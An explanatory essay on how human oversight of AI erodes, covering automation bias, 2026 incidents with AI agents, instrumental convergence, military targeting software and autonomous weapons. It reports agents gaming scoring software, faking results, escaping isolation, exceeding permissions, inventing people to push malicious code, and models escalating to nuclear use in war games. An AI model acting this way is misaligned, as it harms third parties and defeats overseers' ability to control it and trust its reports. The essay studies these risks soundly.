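Human oversight of AI can disappear without any error or malice. An AI agent does well for months, so the company using it checks less of its work and becomes faster and cheaper than its rivals. The rivals then drop their own checks or lose customers. Staff who could do the job by hand leave or get out of practice. Eventually nobody can properly judge the agent's work or switch it off without stopping the business.

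The temptation to skip human review grows as AI gets faster. If a lawyer takes an hour to draft a contract and a colleague takes half an hour to review it, skipping the review saves a third of the total time. If an AI agent drafts the contract in two minutes, skipping the same review saves 94%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Governments have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a practical reason to pay attention to them. If AI did all that work, that reason would weaken. This is much more speculative than the lawyers example, but it relies on the same mechanism.

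Standards can also slip without competition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and it used to give agents open internet access during some tests because it judged the risk acceptable. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### Why a human check can fail

The usual safeguard against these dangers is to have a person approve important decisions. One weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement.

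In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and sort them into the standard categories for breast X-rays. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
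|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare good suggestions with bad ones, so they don't measure how well the same radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real system. A more reliable system would mislead doctors less often, but they might also be less alert when it did.

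A reviewer may also have too little time. Someone who handles 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The reviewer may also have too little information, because the system under review supplies most of it. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated a large incident at OpenAI, they had to use other AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one of the AI agents reading the records described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading. In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had faked some of the displayed results, though METR found only small and obvious trials of the technique.

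Finally, a reviewer may have no real authority to refuse. If every refusal needs a manager's permission and counts as a delay, approval becomes a habit. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The same weaknesses can affect an officer who approves targets.

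### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test in which agents had to break into practice programs by one specified method. The task was impossible for many of them because the method could not work. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

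In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR later found that they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main interest for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system did this sorting, and METR had no time to check it carefully. The agents had found a shortcut to the required answer within hours, but they wrongly expected a further check to catch them, which OpenAI had never set up.

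The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search of the records found only three to six examples of agents considering whether to alert a human. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But the investigation does not show hostility or a plan that reached beyond the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

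AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times, with live internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off, to find out the most the models could do. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer, who could read the code and block it, rejected it.

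Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", recalling stories in which a wish is granted in a way the wisher would never have chosen. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

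At Anthropic, mistaken belief played a much larger part. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real:

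- Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and did not stop.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself back into believing in the simulation. The software ran on 15 real systems.
- A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That describes most of what happened fairly, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, and it is the company's account of its own product. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

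An OpenAI agent also bypassed the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports no sign that it reached patient records. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, lists the case among incidents that happened during training or evaluation. The case shows that an agent can exceed its permissions on a government system, but not what the agent was trying to do.

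The wider record has the same gap. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company with a commercial interest in the subject, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the motives behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

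### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Their case depends on the difference between what a system can do and what people give it the power to do. Organisations grant access slowly, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences, and a system has to prove itself on small jobs first. A system that follows its instructions in unintended ways would therefore fail early, on a job where the failure does little harm.

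People can also control an AI without outwitting it. Engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts by limiting permissions, monitoring behaviour and adding switches that cut in when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, much of human work will become supervising it. They also don't think cautious companies always lose to their competitors. Uber and Cruise had serious accidents with their self-driving cars and left the business, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

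They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter or a bank can catch the fraud later. They advise making society resilient and warn that trying to restrict AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate. Animals have a survival instinct because evolution favoured those that had one. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no such instinct unless someone builds it in.

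The events of 2026 give both arguments some support. Weak passwords, open connections and badly written tests caused much of the damage, and the companies' remedies are the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The agents at OpenAI also gave little priority to their own survival. Several deliberately ended their runs, or risked ending them, to gather information for the others.

### The replies

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people deciding what access a system gets. But at OpenAI, agents broke out of their isolation through a previously unknown software flaw and used credentials that nobody had given them. Early failures help only if someone acts on them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In *The Hugging Face attack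 surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". A defender of the normal view can answer that industries often learn from accidents and this one did limited damage. The remaining dispute is whether companies will impose good controls before an accident too large to learn from, and one summer of incidents is too little evidence to settle it.

The reply to LeCun is that a machine may not need an instinct. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, are useful for very different goals. Bostrom later named the idea instrumental convergence. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

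A simple choice shows why the particular goal hardly matters. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which leaves it a choice among $n$ others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, the probability that carrying on is best is

$$P=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The probability is 75% with three outcomes available and 99% with 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. But the proof concerns agents that choose perfectly and have goals drawn from a wide range. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. Instrumental convergence therefore describes a tendency that training has to overcome, and it doesn't show that every capable system will seek power.

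METR's findings fit this weaker version. Of the 100 agents in its sample, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for almost any task. The agents that gave up their runs also fit it. Some had concluded that they could no longer pass, so continuing would do little for their own score, and the information could help others. An agent with a long-term aim that only it could achieve would have more reason to resist shutdown, but the July incident doesn't show whether current models have such aims.

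### What greater generality would add

None of these dangers requires AGI. Robodebt used only simple arithmetic, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage within one field. Criminals can misuse narrow tools, and a bank can become dependent on a crude scoring program.

A mistake by a more general system could affect many kinds of work at once, and the same model might also be checking that work. If the system were misaligned, it would have more ways to reach its aim, including persuasion, and might be better at recognising a test. Generality also matters for misuse because large projects need a mixture of skills. A narrow hacking agent replaces a hacker, while a general one could also replace the planner, the translator and the accountant, though not yet the people who do the physical work. Oversight would also be harder to restore. If a narrow program fails, a company can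 move staff over from other departments, but a general system might have replaced the staff in all of them.

More capable systems could also reduce some of these problems by making fewer errors and catching errors that people miss. Of the three models at Anthropic, only the newest stopped. The company thinks this may reflect a real improvement, but says it would need more tests to be confident.

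## Which military decisions are being handed to AI?

Armed forces have so far mostly given AI the work that comes before a decision, such as finding objects in images, ranking possible targets and planning how to strike them. Software that does this is called a decision-support system. It recommends or ranks options, and a person formally decides. The United States used one on a large scale against Iran in 2026, and US commanders discussed it publicly.

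### From sensor data to a strike

The American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* how the software company Palantir developed it into the Maven Smart System, which now covers nearly every step from collecting sensor data to striking a target. Anthropic's model Claude became part of the system in late 2024, and commanders can now request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries. Manson (2026) reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that more than 150 data sources feed the system.

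| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Screens incoming data and picks out objects in images and video | Analysts verify and interpret the results |
| Combine | Merges radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted signals into one picture | Commanders read one display instead of eight or nine |
| Rank | Lists targets and orders them by importance | Officers review the list |
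| Plan | Proposes a unit, a munition and a direction of attack | Commanders choose a plan |
| Approve | Has no formal role | Commanders order the strike or refuse it |
| Assess | Reads damage reports and produces a new list within minutes | Officers review the new list |

A person still approves each strike, but the map, ranking and plan they rely on all come from one system. If the software mislabels a building at the start, the mistake appears on every later screen, and automation bias makes the officer less likely to question it. Some targets can also be passed over because of their ranking, without anyone formally approving that decision. An officer who reviews the top 50 targets has no reason to consider the 51st, even if it is a launcher that will fire that night.

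### The campaign against Iran

The US air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the military statements in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in that time, one at a time and without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

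Armed forces review targets in parallel, however, so twenty officers could have spent about 29 minutes on each. Much of the preparation also came before the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning "against this particular target set", as quoted in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The 86-second figure therefore measures how fast the strikes came and is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked them. A better measure would be how long officers spent on targets that the software found, or moved up the list, after the fighting began, but that can't be worked out from the total number of strikes.

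Accounts of what AI contributed also differ. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* says sources told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military uses AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites it identified long ago. Both could be true if the software reranked old targets as well as finding new ones.

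By 6 April the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) had passed 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's pace had a precedent. Israel claimed 1,600 targets in 24 hours at the start of its campaign in Lebanon in September 2024, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. This promise covers who approves a strike, and an officer can keep it even with very little time to think.

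### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Most counts of the dead exceed 150, and most of the victims were children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a Revolutionary Guard site there.

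In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Pentagon investigators later gave a more complicated account, which Bloomberg obtained and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises. The order for an overwhelming first assault had cut the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had reduced its civilian-protection staff. Some Central Command personnel also relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

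The Pentagon has not released the full investigation, and nothing in the reporting shows that AI chose the school. People made the original error and failed to correct it. AI appears to have mattered because staff believed the software was running a check that it was not. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that such systems amplify existing targeting failures. Faster targeting can lead to more strikes based on uncorrected records, much as automation multiplied wrong debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

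### The case for delegation

Commanders want speed because a target may move, and because an enemy that loses its radars and launchers quickly has less time to fire back. The need is greatest in defence. Cooper said Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war. A missile travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers the last 60 kilometres in 30 seconds. If 20 arrive together, an operator who handles them one at a time has 1.5 seconds for each. If a person then had to approve every interception, most of the missiles would get through. Mistakes also tend to do less harm when the target is a missile, provided the software doesn't misidentify an airliner as one.

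AI can also keep soldiers out of danger. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which works with Silicon Valley companies, promises that experimental drones will "put fewer people in the line of fire". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says many claims about what military AI achieves remain untested. Even if the drones do protect soldiers, governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers would die, which is close to what Gubrud feared in 1997.

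Supporters also hope that machines will distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do. People have made deadly targeting mistakes. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. Software could have helped at Minab, since Semafor notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine old intelligence for signs that a target is no longer valid.

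*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84%. The data are from 2024 or earlier, and Maven may have improved a good deal since. They also measure object recognition in images, whereas the error at Minab was in a database. A program could be poor at telling a truck from a missile launcher and still be very good at detecting that a building listed as a barracks has a school's telephone number.

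### American policy and its oversight

US policy in 2026 favoured speed. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force, and in a speech that month he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". The strategy also affected what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The term now includes using models without supplier usage rules that might limit lawful military applications.

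In June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Hegseth announced a new warfare command to develop autonomous weapons, including drones. A separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09, covers weapons that select targets themselves.

For its October report the GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, which included tools that identify targets and improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the results:

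- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six reports of risk aren't necessarily bad news, because a team that finds no risks may not have looked. The three uncertain answers are more worrying, because monitoring is how an organisation would discover that a system has become less accurate or that its users have stopped checking it. But ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, which are guidance in a memo and not binding rules.

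The office that should help them is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A council for sharing advice between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

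### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The demand for models without suppliers' restrictions led to a conflict with Anthropic. The company supports the use of Claude in lethal operations, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes fully autonomous weapons until the technology is reliable and doesn't want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand to remove these two limits from its terms.

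The Pentagon argues that the government should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier's rules could put lives at risk if they led a model to refuse a task during an operation. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from military contracts. Claude was still running inside Maven for the war in Iran at the time, and Manson's sources called it central to the operations. The Pentagon gave contractors six months to stop working with Anthropic, and other companies, including OpenAI, took on its role.

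The two designations led to two court cases with opposite results. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the first designation on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation". Under her ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not further punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

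On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Its ruling differed from the California one mainly because the laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), evidence of two incidents persuaded them. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

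On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. The second designation remains in force for now.

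The Pentagon has a fair point that commanders can't base plans on a tool that may refuse an order. That is a reason to buy a different tool, which Lin's ruling allowed, but it doesn't obviously justify a label that threatens the supplier's other business. Anthropic's limits bind only Anthropic, so a government that wants an autonomous weapon can ask a company with fewer scruples. Congress could set limits for every supplier.

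### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they make a leader's decisions. They put five models of that period through a war game. In each run, copies of one model led eight imaginary countries. Every turn, the copies could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored how severe the chosen actions were.

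All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms against one another. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual training to be a helpful assistant. It justified one strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it." These strikes are better evidence about raw text predictors than about the products people use.

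Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), namely GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two of them led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

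In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is meant for the battlefield rather than for cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

There are good reasons not to read these results as forecasts. Using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences in a scenario that a model can identify as a game, and human players in war games also do things they would never do in office. The designers chose which actions to offer and how to describe them, and offering many military options makes military answers more likely. There were only 21 games, and all of the models are now out of date. No humans played the same scenarios, so the 95% figure has no baseline. When Max Lamparth and colleagues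 compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, they found broad agreement but significant differences in individual choices.

The effect of deadlines may be the most useful finding, because it shows that a model that behaves calmly in one test can behave very differently after a small change in the rules. Such a model could do harm as an adviser, even without the power to launch weapons. If a staff officer asks an AI system for five options during a crisis and four of them escalate, the officer will probably give the commander a more aggressive list.

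### Human control of nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state has announced that it would let AI decide on a nuclear strike, and several have promised to keep that decision under human control. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Russia did not join either of the joint statements.

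The promises differ in scope. A president who personally gives the order satisfies the statement by Biden and Xi, even if software alone detected the attack, classified it as real and planned the response. The 2022 commitment goes further because it also covers the information that leads to the decision. None of the promises provides for inspection, and one state could hardly verify what software another uses in its command centres.

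A false alarm in 1983 shows why the information matters. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a warning system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even if a warning system is very accurate, almost all its alarms will be false. AI might help by comparing data from more sensors and giving leaders a few more minutes to think. But it might also produce fluent, detailed warnings that an officer in Petrov's position would find harder to doubt.

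## Can weapons already choose and attack targets by themselves?

Yes, and simple weapons have done so for a long time. A naval mine explodes when a ship comes close enough, without anyone approving that particular target. An autonomous weapon system is any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Targeting software such as Maven doesn't qualify because an officer still gives the order to strike. Armed forces have mostly limited autonomous weapons to a few defensive jobs, and governments now disagree about how far to expand their use.

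### Two definitions and three weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. It applies force when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the outline of a type of tank. "Selecting" a target means only making this match, so an autonomous weapon doesn't need AI.

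The US Department of Defense uses almost the same test in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. It also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

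| Weapon | ICRC | US directive | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Autonomous | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it |
| Drone that homes on a truck a person picked | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | The target |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks whatever fits its profile | Autonomous | Autonomous | The area, the time and the profile |

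The definitions agree on all three weapons but differ on others. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) does not apply to mines. The American phrase about groups of targets could also lead to a different classification. If an operator sends a drone against a column of ten trucks and the software picks the truck, the Pentagon could call the drone semi-autonomous, but the drone has arguably selected its own target under the ICRC's definition.

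A homing drone can also become a searching one in mid-flight. If an operator locks it on to a truck, the truck may pass behind some trees and three similar trucks may come out on the other side. The software then follows the truck that best matches the original target, and by then the operator may have lost the video feed.

### What the American directive requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then leave the rest to the weapon. A person therefore doesn't have to approve every attack, though the directive is often misread that way. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but officials must certify that a weapon which selects its own targets and uses physical force meets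 this standard, with an exception for some supervised defensive systems. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this certification, so whether the drone in the truck example needs it depends on its category.

The Arms Control Association points out that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level is, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text a missed opportunity to clear this up. One argument for leaving it open is that no fixed rule would suit both a ship's gun, which has seconds to react, and an officer planning to attack a building in a town, who may have hours. But without a definition, the Pentagon decides for itself whether it has met its own standard.

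The US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in November of that year and amended it in 2017. On 25 January 2023 it replaced the directive, the only major revision so far, but kept the standard of human judgement. The 2023 text still seems to be in force, since Tan (2026) argued in July 2026, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that its definitions needed an update.

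### Why jamming favours onboard autonomy

Many small attack drones depend on a radio link to send video to a pilot and receive steering commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the drone can't pick out the commands. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the noise arrives 400 times as strong as the commands. The link therefore tends to fail when the drone is near its target and the pilot needs it most.

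One remedy for jamming is to steer the drone through a long optical cable, which can't be jammed but limits its range and can snag. The other is to have software on the drone do more of the pilot's work. At first the software might only hold a course toward a target that the pilot has already marked. That doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, and the drone then has to turn back, crash or search for one by itself. Jamming doesn't force anyone to choose the search, but the alternatives mean abandoning the attack or losing the drone.

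Shortages of pilots also encourage the use of more autonomous drones. Operators in Ukraine increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand, according to the RBC-Ukraine news report *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect a person to keep deciding whether to strike.

These systems are narrow and not close to AGI. A drone's image-recognition program may be good at picking out armoured vehicles from above but unable to do anything else. It can't work out that a truck has stopped because the driver wants to surrender. Its makers have given a very limited machine authority over lethal force, which requires no breakthrough in AI.

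### The evidence from Ukraine

On 10 June 2026 a report claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets without human control. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes the details to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said the drones had no working communications link and relied on onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. A developer has a commercial reason to advertise such a success, and the account doesn't make clear what the software was looking for.

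In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Unless the explosion destroyed the antenna, its absence is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering by radio, but much weaker evidence about who chose the target. A person could have picked it beforehand, as with a cruise missile. The drone could have used its chip and cameras to compare the view below with a stored picture of one particular building, in which case neither definition would count it as autonomous. Investigators would need its software and instructions to determine whether it chose the target itself.

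Older cases have the same problem. In 2021 a UN report suggested that the first attack by an autonomous drone might already have happened in Libya, according to Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, a Romanian summary of Reuters. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in an attack. Even activists who want a treaty say only that such drones have struck in select instances and aren't yet widely used, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

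Defensive systems can certainly choose and attack targets by themselves. The ICRC reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, typically against missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians, and a person can almost always watch and intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are relaxing these limits, and no treaty specific to autonomous weapons requires them.

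### The case for limits

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where, whereas someone who fires a rifle knows roughly what the bullet will hit. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Before launching a drone to look for military trucks over 20 square kilometres for three hours, they would have to allow for a farmer who bought an old army truck and a driver who parks beside a clinic. They might manage to judge every possible strike if the drone were limited to one crossroads for five minutes. The judgement would be harder if the software kept learning after launch, because the version that attacks would differ from the one commanders tested. An enemy could also deliberately show the software misleading sights.

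Telling soldiers from civilians is harder than recognising a tank. Suppose an area contains 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and a program labels 95% of each group correctly. It labels 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters, so 72% of the people it would attack are civilians. It would do much better in a trench with no civilians nearby, but even there the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a soldier can gain that protection within a second. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Some objects are also hard to classify. A warship is always a military target, but a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon.

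If an autonomous weapon hits the wrong bus, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. The commander relied on a certificate, the certifier on test results, and the engineers on their training data, while the operator only switched the weapon on. Critics call this the accountability gap. In law, the people who plan and launch an attack remain responsible for it, and the ICRC insists that they can't delegate that responsibility to a machine. The difficulty is more in proving guilt, because war crimes usually require intent, or something close to it, and each of these people may have acted reasonably. A court could convict nobody, or convict the operator, who had the least control over the design.

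Some opponents would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in 2021 that robots "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life", as quoted in The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The same is true of an artillery shell, but a person chose where to fire it and could have decided not to after seeing who was there. Whether this difference justifies a ban is a moral question that better accuracy can't settle.

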